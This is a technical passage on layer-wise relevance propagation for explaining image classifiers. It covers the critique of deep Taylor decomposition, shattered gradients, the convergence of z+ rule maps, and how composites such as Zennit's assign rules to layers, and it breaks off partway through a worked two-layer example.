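Montavon and colleagues also tested a version without the constant. They trained a small model to predict the relevance of each neuron from the activations below it, and decomposed that model instead. On a digit network with two hidden layers, the maps were about as good as those from the version with the constant, so the approximation did no visible harm there. Results from such a shallow network are weak evidence about one with sixteen layers.

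In the version with the constant, the derivation for each layer assumes that the z+ rule has already been applied to the layer above. Montavon and colleagues conclude that every layer except the first must use the z+ rule. The original theory therefore supports applying one rule almost uniformly.

### The objection of Sixt and Landgraf

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines where the root points may lie. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is therefore exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region, the gradient may be quite different, and the error has no bound.

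Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region where a root may lie. A root at any layer must stay within a linear region of all the layers above it combined. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the permitted region may be tiny. This weakens a main reason for expanding neuron by neuron, that suitable roots would be easier to find.

If the roots stay in the region and remain fixed when the input moves slightly, relevance within the region equals a fixed offset plus the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero and no offset, this is gradient × input. If the roots stay in the region but move with the input, the formula gains a term that depends on how they move. The theory does not limit this movement, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

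Montavon and colleagues' 2017 tutorial uses a small network that computes the larger of two positive inputs. Its hidden neurons are max(0, x_1 − x_2), max(0, x_2 − x_1) and max(0, x_1 + x_2), and its output is half their sum. At (3, 2), gradient × input gives relevances of 3 and 0, while the z+ rule gives 2 and 1, with roots at (2, 2) and (0, 0) for the two active neurons. Raising x_2 to 2.5 leaves the output at 3, but under the z+ rule the first root moves to (2.5, 2.5) and the relevances become 1.75 and 1.25. This change comes entirely from the movement of a root that the user selected, because if both roots stayed where they were, the relevances would remain 2 and 1, as the gradient would suggest.

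The tutorial uses the same network to argue for the deep Taylor rules. When x_2 overtakes x_1 at a value of 3, gradient × input jumps from (3, 0) to (0, 3), whereas the z+ relevances pass smoothly through (1.5, 1.5). This is an advantage, since nearly identical inputs should have similar explanations. But the smoothness follows from the formula of the z+ rule, so it does not depend on the Taylor argument.

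Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots stay in the region in practice. They built an untrained network of three ReLU layers, with ten inputs and random weights, and compared the gradient at 1,000 random inputs with the gradient at the corresponding roots. Each root should have had the same gradient as its input. None of the four rules (LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z+) achieved this for every root, and in one case only 38.7% of the roots matched. Some roots left the network's output unchanged, so they could not explain that output.

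A single counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, but some of the points tested here below the top layer may not be roots in the sense of the theory. The published pseudocode moves each point until the neuron's total has fallen by R_j. A true root requires a fall of z_j, which equals R_j only if c_j is 1. The proofs do not rely on this experiment.

Requiring biases to be zero or negative doesn't solve the problem. Montavon and colleagues introduced this condition so that an input of zeros would always be a root. Sixt and Landgraf point out that with negative biases, both the output and the gradient are zero at that input, so it lies in a different region from any input with a positive output. Smooth activation functions would remove the regions, but each layer would then add higher-order derivatives.

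### The defence, and later use of the theory

Defenders of the rules also cite experimental results. Arras, Osman and Samek reported in 2022 that maps from the z+ rule closely matched the right objects in a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and others had found earlier that repeated use of the z+ rule makes maps insensitive to the upper layers, but Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that this might matter mainly in very deep networks.

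Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. The highlighted regions changed when the question changed, but the map looked the same when it was computed for a wrong answer to the same question. They attribute this to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The maps could therefore highlight the object the question asks about without reflecting which answer is being explained. This weakens the benchmark result as a defence of the z+ rule, though it has no bearing on the proofs.

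The theory is still in use. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) contrasts rules designed by trial with rules derived from Taylor expansions. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) describes LRP as based on deep Taylor decomposition but applies different rules to different layers, a mixture that the original derivation does not cover. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses the theory more modestly. It allows the expansion to be taken at any reference point, not only a root, and collects all terms that do not belong to an input, including the approximation error, into a bias term. This avoids the search for a root, but the user must decide what to do with the bias.

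### What remains for experiment

The derivation does give a reason to match the rule to the range of a layer's inputs, and so to treat the pixels differently from the hidden layers. It also yields rules for which the conservation and sign of relevance are easy to prove, at least without positive biases. Trained networks often have positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues had to let these biases absorb relevance in CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

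Deep Taylor decomposition does not settle whether a hidden layer should use LRP-0, LRP-γ or the z+ rule, what values γ and ε should have, or at what depth to switch rules. Montavon and colleagues' 2015 comparison already pointed to this gap. Their deep Taylor maps needed no tuning, but the tuned LRP maps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work.

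The 2017 tutorial advises trying other rules if the defaults give unsatisfactory maps, and selecting among them by pixel-flipping, a perturbation test that removes the most relevant pixels first and records how fast the output falls. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Montavon and others based their 2019 recommendation to combine LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ on properties such as spurious variations and the spreading of relevance. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the greater faithfulness of composites as an empirical finding.

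## Why one rule for every layer fails

Deep Taylor decomposition favours the z+ rule in almost every layer, while conservation alone would also allow LRP-0 throughout. Both choices give poor maps in deep networks. Uniform LRP-0 gives noisy maps that can change a great deal when the image hardly changes. Maps from the uniform z+ rule are smooth, but they hardly change when the user asks about a different class.

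### Uniform LRP-0 and the gradient

The identity between uniform LRP-0 and gradient × input in ReLU networks has a second proof, which helps to explain the noise. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, follow relevance through two layers at once. The relevance that travels from neuron k through neuron j to neuron i is

(a_i w_ij / a_j) · (a_j w_jk / a_k) · R_k = a_i w_ij w_jk · (R_k / a_k)

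The activation of the middle neuron cancels. The same happens in every further layer, and at the top R_k / a_k equals one, because the explained output's relevance is its own logit. This leaves

R_i = a_i · Σ_paths (product of the weights along the path)

where the sum runs over all paths from neuron i to the output that pass only through active neurons. An active ReLU neuron passes on any small change in its total, and an inactive one blocks it, so this sum is the derivative of the output with respect to a_i.

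The identity holds only if the denominators include the biases, relevance starts from the logit, and max-pooling layers pass relevance back as the gradient does. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so it must send all of the window's relevance to that activation's location rather than spread it over the window.

A small ε barely changes the map. LRP-ε multiplies the product for each path by a_j / (a_j + ε) for every neuron j on the path. With ε = 0.01, a path through fifteen neurons with activations of 1 loses 14% of its value. Rescaling the map for display removes this loss, because all such paths shrink by the same share. Paths through weakly active neurons shrink more, by 76% if the activations are 0.1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues accordingly describe the maps from uniform LRP-ε as highly similar to gradient × input.

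The remaining difference between LRP-0 and LRP-ε can still matter in practice. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that LRP-ε works better than LRP-0 for optimising LRP maps during training. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* warns that ε is a fairly arbitrary value that may add noise or dampen the explanation.

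### Shattered gradients

Uniform LRP-0 multiplies the input by the gradient, so any noise in the gradient also appears in the attributions. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this noise in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network took one number as input and had 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

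In a network with one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. A graph of the derivatives resembled brown noise, in which each value equals the previous one plus a small random step. With 24 layers, the graph resembled white noise, in which each value is independent of its neighbours. Balduzzi and colleagues call this loss of structure "shattering".

The shallow case is easy to follow. Suppose that hidden neuron i switches on when the input x exceeds a threshold b_i, and that its weight to the output is w_i. If all the weights from the input are 1, the derivative is

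df/dx = Σ w_i, summed over the neurons with b_i < x

A small step in x crosses only a few thresholds, so it changes only a few terms in a long sum.

In a deep network, a single neuron lies on a huge number of paths, and switching it off removes all of them from the sum. Balduzzi and colleagues work out the effect by counting paths. Suppose that each of L layers has N neurons, that any input activates half of them, and that any two inputs have a quarter of them active in common. Of the N^L paths, (N/2)^L are then active for one input and (N/4)^L for both. With a common random initialisation, each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 2/N. The product of the weights along a path then has a variance of (2/N)^L, and the products for different paths are uncorrelated. This gives

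variance of the gradient = (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1
covariance of the two gradients = (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L

The correlation between the gradients therefore halves with every layer. It is 0.25 after two layers and about 0.00003 after fifteen, the number of hidden layers in VGG-16.

Nearby inputs share more active neurons than the calculation assumes. If a share q of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, the same count gives a correlation of q^L after L layers. With q = 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 after two layers but only 0.21 after fifteen. Shallow networks avoid shattering because small differences in active neurons compound over only a few layers.

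The theorem concerns gradients at different inputs, whereas the visible noise is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one map. The two are plausibly linked because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. Neighbouring pixels affect the output through slightly shifted patches, which activate different sets of neurons, so after many layers two pixels on the same smooth surface can have derivatives of different size and sign.

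Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering but don't say by how much. The assumption about shared active neurons also holds, on average, only with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread. Without it, inputs share more active neurons in deeper layers. The calculation therefore describes a mechanism but can't predict how noisy a trained network's map will be.

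The correlation also depends on the network's architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. With batch normalisation, their correlation falls roughly as 1/√L instead of 1/2^L. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 for a residual network with 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network also scales down the part that bypasses the skip connection by a factor of ten. Balduzzi and colleagues tested convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They found that the gradients of different images lost their structure with depth in plain networks but kept much of it in residual ones.

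Ancona and colleagues found high-frequency noise in the maps that gradient-based methods produced for Inception V3, a deep image classifier. All the gradient-based methods they tested also often gave the wrong sign when compared with the change in output after setting pixels to zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that using LRP-0 in every layer of VGG-16 gives overly complex maps, but that the rule works well on shallow networks such as LeNet-5, an early digit classifier.

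### The z+ rule as a product of matrices

The z+ rule avoids this noise because it never assigns shares of opposite sign. But the same property causes the opposite failure. For each layer, one can write the rule's shares as a matrix Z, with one row for each input neuron i and one column for each output neuron j:

Z_ij = z_ij⁺ / P_j

Multiplying a layer's matrix Z by the relevances of its output neurons gives the relevances of its input neurons. Every entry of Z is zero or positive, and each column sums to one. Passing relevance back through k layers multiplies it by C = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_k, where Z_1 belongs to the layer next to the input.

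Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that such a product tends towards a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. More exactly, let A_1, A_2, A_3, … be non-negative matrices of bounded size, with no column of zeros, that approach a limit. If the sizes vary, the matrices of each size must approach their own limit. Provided that no column of a limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, the product approaches

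A_1 A_2 A_3 … → c γᵀ

where c is a fixed column and γᵀ is a row of numbers that scale it.

The proof can be pictured by drawing the columns of A_1 as arrows from the origin. None has a negative component, so the angle between any two is at most 90 degrees. Each column of A_1 A_2 is a mixture of these arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies within the cone they span. Multiplying by A_3 mixes the columns again in the same way. The largest angle between columns can therefore never grow, and Sixt and colleagues show that it must shrink to zero unless the matrices approach one of the excluded forms. Orthogonal columns are excluded because non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entries in the same row. Neurons with such columns share no inputs, so their relevance does not mix.

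Four small matrices show how quickly this happens. Each column contains the shares that one neuron gives to its two inputs.

| Layer, counted from the input | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) |

Multiplying the first two matrices gives a first column of 0.6 · (0.8, 0.2) + 0.4 · (0.3, 0.7) = (0.6, 0.4). Continuing in this way gives the following products.

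| Layers multiplied | First column | Second column | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 52.8° |
| 1–2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 22.6° |
| 1–3 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.48, 0.52) | 6.9° |
| 1–4 | (0.534, 0.466) | (0.504, 0.496) | 3.4° |

Suppose the two top neurons stand for a cat and a dog, and each is given a relevance of 1 when it is explained. The columns are then the maps for the two classes. With one layer, the cat map assigns more relevance to the first input and the dog map assigns more to the second. With four layers, both maps divide the relevance almost evenly between the inputs.

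### Why the explained class hardly matters

Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector v gives

c γᵀ v = (γᵀ v) · c

The bracket is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c. For the z+ rule, every column of the product sums to one, so all the columns become equal and the map becomes c times the total relevance. By conservation, this total is the logit. Two classes may have different logits, but rescaling the maps for display removes the difference.

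Only the weights into the logits belong to a particular class. If the layers below turn every relevance vector into the same map, these weights can change only the map's scale, or reverse its sign if the logit is negative. The map still depends on the image, since the activations in the lower layers determine its pattern. It can therefore outline an object accurately without showing why the network chose one class over another.

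Real networks have a limited number of layers, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if it covered a single location. The columns of the product approached a common direction exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, their directions were the same to within floating-point precision, even when half of the matrix entries were zero.

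Real convolutions mix relevance more slowly. In a 1 × 1 convolution, each location takes input only from the same location in the layer below, so relevance never moves sideways. The columns for different locations are orthogonal, and convergence occurs only within each location. Overlapping 3 × 3 patches spread relevance sideways gradually. Fully connected layers mix all locations at once. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have only a 7 × 7 grid of locations, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions there mix relevance across most of the grid.

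### Measuring the convergence

To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance in the final layer with random numbers, passed these down to the input, and repeated the process with another set of random numbers. At each layer on the way down, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two resulting relevance vectors a and b:

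cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so the layers above can no longer change the pattern. In convolutional layers, the cosine was computed separately at each location. Comparing the two largest singular values of the full matrix product would also reveal convergence, but takes much more computation.

The experiments used three networks: a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Five random vectors for each of 200 validation images gave 1,000 paths.

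Uniform LRP-0 did not converge. The z+ rule was among the three fastest methods to converge, and its median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. α2β1 also converged, to at least 0.99. α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier. Sixt and colleagues had added this unusual setting because chains of matrices in their simulations still converged when the negative entries had only moderate weight.

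A rough estimate suggests why negative shares alone do not stop relevance vectors from converging. Suppose that fully connected layers have n neurons each and all contributions have the same size and random signs. Each backward step of LRP-αβ then multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors with the same total by about (α + β)/√n. For n = 512, this factor is 0.13 for α2β1 and 0.40 for α5β4, so the difference still fades within a few layers. In LRP-0, the ratio (P_j + N_j)/z_j replaces α + β. This ratio is typically around √n because random contributions nearly cancel, so the difference does not fade.

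Results for DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and others, point more directly to the role of negative relevance. The method compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. It converged only when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction.

Random relevance vectors may differ from those in real explanations, so a direct comparison of classes is also needed. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between about 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, they used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After scaling both maps to the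 range from 0 to 1, they reported that their difference had an L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences, of only 0.000371. Their tests with randomised weights were consistent with these results.

The problem may have gone largely unnoticed for several reasons. No one knows what the correct map of a real image looks like, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Popular image datasets also tend to show one object per picture, and a map that outlines the only object looks right for its class. In some applications, the failure may do little harm. For example, researchers used the z+ rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be predictive and the image has no competing object.

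Contrastive LRP, an earlier remedy that Gu and others proposed in 2018, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the class being explained. This removes what the two maps have in common and magnifies the small remainder, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the layers below still converge.

### An explanation based on alignment

The rank-1 theorem requires non-negative matrices, but some methods that allow negative entries also give maps that barely depend on the upper layers. Guided Backprop, for example, follows the ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for this method and the z+ rule.

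One paper defines a negative filtering rule as one that follows the gradient backwards but removes some terms, so that the result has a larger inner product with the layer's activations. It claims that such rules pull the attribution map towards the input itself, and measures this alignment by the cosine between the two.

In a hidden layer with random weights, each neuron has a vector of incoming weights and is active only if that vector is within 90 degrees of the input x. If there are many neurons and their vectors point equally in all directions, the active ones sum to a vector close to the direction of x, because the components perpendicular to x cancel. The ordinary gradient multiplies some of these vectors by negative numbers, which makes the sum much less aligned with x. A filtering rule removes the negative terms. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map then approximates the input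 when the number of neurons is large.

A second theorem describes how alignment passes from one layer to the layer below. If a hidden layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, and the relevance arriving at that layer is perfectly aligned with its activations, the resulting map is at least as well aligned with the input as one that starts from random relevance. Each layer can therefore help align the relevance in the layer below. The class being explained affects the map only through the relevance that arrives from above, and this relevance moves towards the same activations whichever class the user selects.

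Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary gradient with a filtering rule in one layer after another, starting at the top. Alignment with the input rose as they replaced more layers. It was clearly stronger in networks with random weights than in trained networks, whose weight vectors were less orthogonal and varied more in length, so the theorems describe trained networks only loosely.

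The z+ rule also fits the definition only approximately. It scales the relevance passing through neuron j by z_j / P_j, which varies between neurons, but Zheng and colleagues treat this scaling as a single constant that disappears when the map is rescaled.

They present another experiment as evidence against the rank-1 explanation. Replacing the weights in the upper layers with random numbers left the maps much the same, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. In fully connected layers, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. They argue that under the rank-1 theory, neither change should affect the maps. The test is less decisive than they suggest, because removing so many weights can create the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes.

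Both explanations imply that the map depends mainly on the activations in the lower layers. Zheng and colleagues interpret this more favourably, as showing which input information the network uses. The dependence on activations would also explain why these maps can do well in tests that remove the most relevant pixels. Pixels with high scores feed many active neurons, so removing them is likely to disrupt the prediction whichever class the map was meant to explain.

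### The trade-off over negative relevance

Negative relevance lets the maps of two classes differ, but it also lets large scores of opposite sign build up. Under α5β4, the sizes of the messages from one neuron sum to 9 times its relevance, compared with 3 times under α2β1. Under LRP-0, the sum has no fixed limit. Messages of opposite sign partly cancel at the same neuron, but the remainder is sensitive to small changes in the activations. The noisier maps from α5β4 are consistent with this.

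Two maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the classes they explain. Kohlbrenner and colleagues made maps for the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" from one photograph that contained both animals. Whether they applied LRP-0 or the z+ rule to every layer, the maps for the two classes highlighted much the same areas. LRP-0 preserves the influence of the class in principle, but noise can make that influence hard to see.

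Both failures build up with depth. Under LRP-0, a small difference in active neurons compounds from layer to layer, while under the z+ rule the cone of possible maps narrows at each step. Either rule can therefore work reasonably well over a few layers but fail over sixteen. This is the main argument for using LRP-0 or LRP-ε only near the output and a rule that favours positive contributions in the layers below. However, Sixt and colleagues found that the lower layers of such composites still converge.

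## How rules are assigned to layers in a composite

A composite assigns a propagation rule to each layer of the network. Koenen and Wright note that users can set the rules individually because, under every rule, a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. A layer therefore needs only its own weights and activations and the relevance from the layer above, whichever rule produced that relevance. If every rule in a composite conserves relevance, the composite does too.

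Most composites for image classifiers use LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and an input-layer rule at the pixels. Published recipes differ in where they switch from one rule to the next.

### Recipes by layer type and by depth

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the practice that had become common by 2019, which is to choose the rule by layer type. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) gives code for a recipe that also varies the rule with depth. He last updated the code in 2019, to follow the strategy in an overview chapter on LRP that he and others published that year. The two recipes assign rules to the layers of VGG-16 as follows.

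| Part of VGG-16 | Recipe by type | Recipe by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε | LRP-0 |
| Convolutional layers 8–13 | z+ or α2β1 | LRP-ε |
| Convolutional layers 2–7 | z+ or α2β1 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | flat or z^B | z^B |

The two recipes differ mainly in the upper half of the convolutional layers. There, the recipe by type favours positive contributions, while the recipe by depth treats positive and negative contributions alike and only suppresses neurons whose contributions sum to a small total. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a third recipe, with LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, LRP-γ in every convolutional layer except the first, and z^B in the first.

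All three versions contradict Sarpong and Commey, who place LRP-γ in the upper layers. Montavon's code for VGG-16 applies LRP-γ from just above the pixel layer up to the third of the five pooling layers. He describes the same order (LRP-0 at the top, then LRP-ε, then LRP-γ) for a digit classifier that has only fully connected layers, so the order doesn't depend on having convolutions.

Two composites described as using LRP-ε can also differ greatly in how much relevance the rule absorbs, depending on the value of ε. In Montavon's code, ε is a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's totals. A neuron whose total equals the root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, and one with a tenth of that total passes on 29%. The rule covers six convolutional and two pooling layers, so a path through neurons of the first kind keeps only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its relevance. With ε = 0.000001, as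 in the composites of the Zennit library, almost nothing is lost.

The user also chooses the value of γ, which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) call a free parameter in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Montavon uses 0.1 for the digit classifier and 0.25, now the usual value, for VGG-16.

### Reasons for the order

Maps for different classes start to differ at the top layer, because only the weights into the logits belong to a particular class. Suppose a hidden neuron raises the logit for "tiger cat" and lowers the one for "Bernese mountain dog". LRP-0 gives the neuron positive relevance in the cat map and negative relevance in the dog map. The z+ rule gives it positive relevance in the cat map but none in the dog map, so the evidence against the dog is lost at the first step.

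This loss is worse in fully connected layers because the z+ rule mixes the relevance of all locations there. LRP-αβ can also reverse the signs of the whole map when the logits are negative. LRP-0 avoids both problems, and although it is noisy, the noise grows little over three layers. By the estimate in the previous section, if two inputs share 90% of their active neurons at each layer, their gradients have a correlation of 0.73 after three layers and 0.21 after fifteen.

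In lower layers, noise becomes the bigger problem. LRP-ε removes some of it by suppressing neurons whose incoming contributions nearly cancel, while LRP-γ and LRP-αβ limit the size of the messages directly. LRP-γ also spreads relevance over more of the inputs that activated a filter, which makes the map easier to read.

According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, LRP-αβ suits convolutional layers because their filters take inputs from ReLUs and pass outputs to ReLUs. This guarantees the two conditions the rule needs, which are non-negative inputs and a positive total for every active neuron. The first convolutional layer isn't guaranteed non-negative inputs and the top layer isn't guaranteed positive totals, so the recipe uses other rules there.

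*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* offers another argument for LRP-γ. In its tests, LRP-ε already located the right objects well at the final layer, so the layers below mainly had to preserve the sign of that relevance down to the pixels. LRP-γ does this by suppressing negative contributions. This is a good reason to use it for locating objects, but a weaker one for finding which details counted against a class, because a feature that inhibited a useful filter in a lower layer then receives little or no negative relevance.

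Samek (2019), in *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments*, describes the practice as explaining each type of layer with the best rule according to deep Taylor decomposition. The theory guides the choice of rule at the pixel layer but largely leaves it open at the hidden layers, so the reasons above rest more on experience with deep networks.

The choice of rule for each layer also depends on the architecture. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have few or no convolutional layers. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* applies LRP-ε to both linear layers of a standard block.

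### The pixel layer

Montavon stops LRP-γ one layer above the pixels, whose values can be negative because his VGG-16 code subtracts an average from each colour channel before dividing by a standard deviation.

The z^B rule needs the limits of the rescaled values, and these differ by channel:

| Channel | Value of no light | Value of full light |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | −2.04 | 2.43 |
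| Blue | −1.80 | 2.64 |

The code computes a relevance for each channel and adds the three together to get one score per pixel.

Montavon's digit maps show why the bounds matter. The digits are white on black, with pixel values from −1 for black to 1 for white, so a blank pixel is at its lower bound. If its weight into a neuron is positive, the z^B rule gives it nothing, since the pixel could not have contributed less. If its weight is −w, its numerator is 2w, because a white pixel would have lowered the total by 2w. Blank areas therefore receive credit where ink would have lowered the total. In the map for a "3", two bars beside the digit are red where ink would have turned it into an "8". The gap at the top of a "4" is also red, as it was in the LRP-0 maps of Bach and colleagues.

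The flat rule needs no bounds, and it loses little detail in a first layer with patches of 3 × 3 pixels.

For a photograph of a castle, the map from Montavon's composite showed the castle's outline in red, and a traffic sign and a roof on the left partly in blue. The network also gave "street sign" a fairly high logit (7.1, compared with 11.0 for "castle"), so a negative score for the sign is plausible. But a single demonstration image is weak evidence that this composite is better than another.

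### Moving the boundary of the flat rule

Users can extend the flat rule beyond the first layer, which changes what the map shows. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. Without the flat rule, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the pattern of the fur. Applying the rule to the three lowest convolutional layers makes the map coarser. When the rule is applied to all convolutional and pooling layers, the map shows only the general region where the cat is.

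The flat rule ignores activations and weights, so below the boundary layer the backward pass blurs relevance the same way for every input. The map then shows where the relevant neurons in the boundary layer are, but not which pixels activated them. Neurons in a low layer respond to edges and textures within a small area, while each neuron at the top of the convolutional stack responds to larger parts of objects and covers most of the image.

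The architecture determines the size of the blur. In VGG-16, a neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the third on 10 × 10, and one at the top of the stack on 212 × 212 in a 224 × 224 image. Applying the flat rule to the whole stack could therefore spread relevance from each top neuron to nearly every pixel.

The map still has some shape, because repeated averaging concentrates relevance near the centre. In one dimension, an even spread over three neighbouring positions has a variance of 2/3, and an even spread over two has a variance of 1/4. Each pooling layer doubles the distance in pixels between positions, which multiplies later variances by four. Summed over all thirteen convolutional and five pooling layers, the variance is about 764, which gives a standard deviation of 28 pixels. Neighbouring neurons at the top of the stack are 32 pixels apart, so the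 map looks like a smooth version of the 7 × 7 grid there and cannot separate two objects that are much less than 32 pixels apart.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare the coarsest version to class activation mapping, a method that computes the evidence for a class on the grid at the top of the convolutional layers and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Unlike that method, the LRP version includes negative relevance. With the flat rule in every convolutional layer and LRP-ε above, the coarse map highlights the right animal, whereas LRP-αβ in every layer highlights both. This suggests that using LRP-αβ in the upper layers removes the distinction between the classes.

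A user may need a coarse map. Researchers have moved the boundary to compare networks with different numbers of layers, whose maps would otherwise differ in resolution, and to make maps easier for investigators to read. But a user who wants to know whether the network relied on the fur or the shape of the ears needs a low boundary.

### Ready-made composites in Zennit

Zennit includes five composites that combine LRP rules, and a sixth that uses the z+ rule throughout and so reproduces Excitation Backprop.

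| Composite | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Other fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | no special rule | z+ | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | flat | z+ | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | no special rule | α2β1 | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | flat | α2β1 | LRP-ε |
| EpsilonGammaBox | z^B | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-ε |
| ExcitationBackprop | no special rule | z+ | z+ |

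The library also lists DeconvNet, GuidedBackprop and BetaSmooth as composites, but these only change how the gradient passes through ReLUs. EpsilonGammaBox is the only composite that requires the user to supply arguments (the pixel bounds). The reference page assigns z^B to the first convolutional layer, while the Zennit user guide assigns it to the first layer, whether convolutional or fully connected. The difference matters only for networks that begin with a fully connected layer.

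In EpsilonPlus and EpsilonPlusFlat, all the rules below the fully connected layers preserve the sign of relevance. Any negative area in the map must therefore come from neurons that received negative relevance from the fully connected layers. With α2β1 or LRP-γ, the convolutional layers can also introduce negative relevance.

All five composites choose rules by layer type, so the same composite can behave very differently in different networks. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, whereas ResNet-50 has only one. In ResNet-50, EpsilonPlusFlat therefore applies LRP-ε to only that layer and the z+ rule to almost everything else, which is close to using the z+ rule throughout. The differences between classes that arise in the last layer must then persist through dozens of convolutional layers. A Zennit tutorial on VGG and ResNet classifiers nevertheless uses this composite to demonstrate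 LRP.

None of the ready-made composites follows the recipe by depth, but users can build one that does. Zennit can assign rules by layer name as well as by type, and it can search a list of composites in order and use the first rule that matches. A user could assign LRP-ε with a larger ε to the six upper convolutional layers of VGG-16 by name and leave the rest to EpsilonGammaBox. A custom composite needs to cover every layer with weights, because Zennit uses the ordinary gradient wherever no rule matches, and the result would then mix gradients with relevance.

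Pooling layers also need a rule. Montavon treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, while Zennit keeps the gradient's behaviour and sends all the relevance to the largest activation. If a window contains activations of 4, 3, 3 and 0, Zennit assigns all the relevance to the first. Montavon's method assigns shares of 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%. These shares are the same with LRP-0 and LRP-γ because all the weights are equal and positive. Montavon's method spreads relevance more smoothly, so two programs can produce visibly different maps from the same list of rules.

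All five composites divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution at average pooling layers and where the network adds two branches. Batch normalisation layers need separate preparation before LRP can treat them properly.

### A two-layer example

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what each part of a composite does. It has three inputs, three ReLU neurons and two classes, and no biases:

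h_1 = max(0, 3x_1 − 2x_2 + x_3)
h_2 = max(0, −2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)
h_3 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)

A = h_1 − h_2 + h_3
B = −h_1 + h_2 + h_3

At x = (1, 1, 1), the hidden activations are 2, 1 and 3, and the logits are 4 for A and 2 for B. Input 1 activates h_1, which supports A, and input 2 activates h_2, which supports B.

Take a composite with LRP-0 in the upper layer and the z+ rule in the lower one. For class A, LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2, −1 and 3. The z+ rule then divides each of these among the inputs that contributed positively:

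| Hidden neuron | Relevance | To input 1 | To input 2 | To input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
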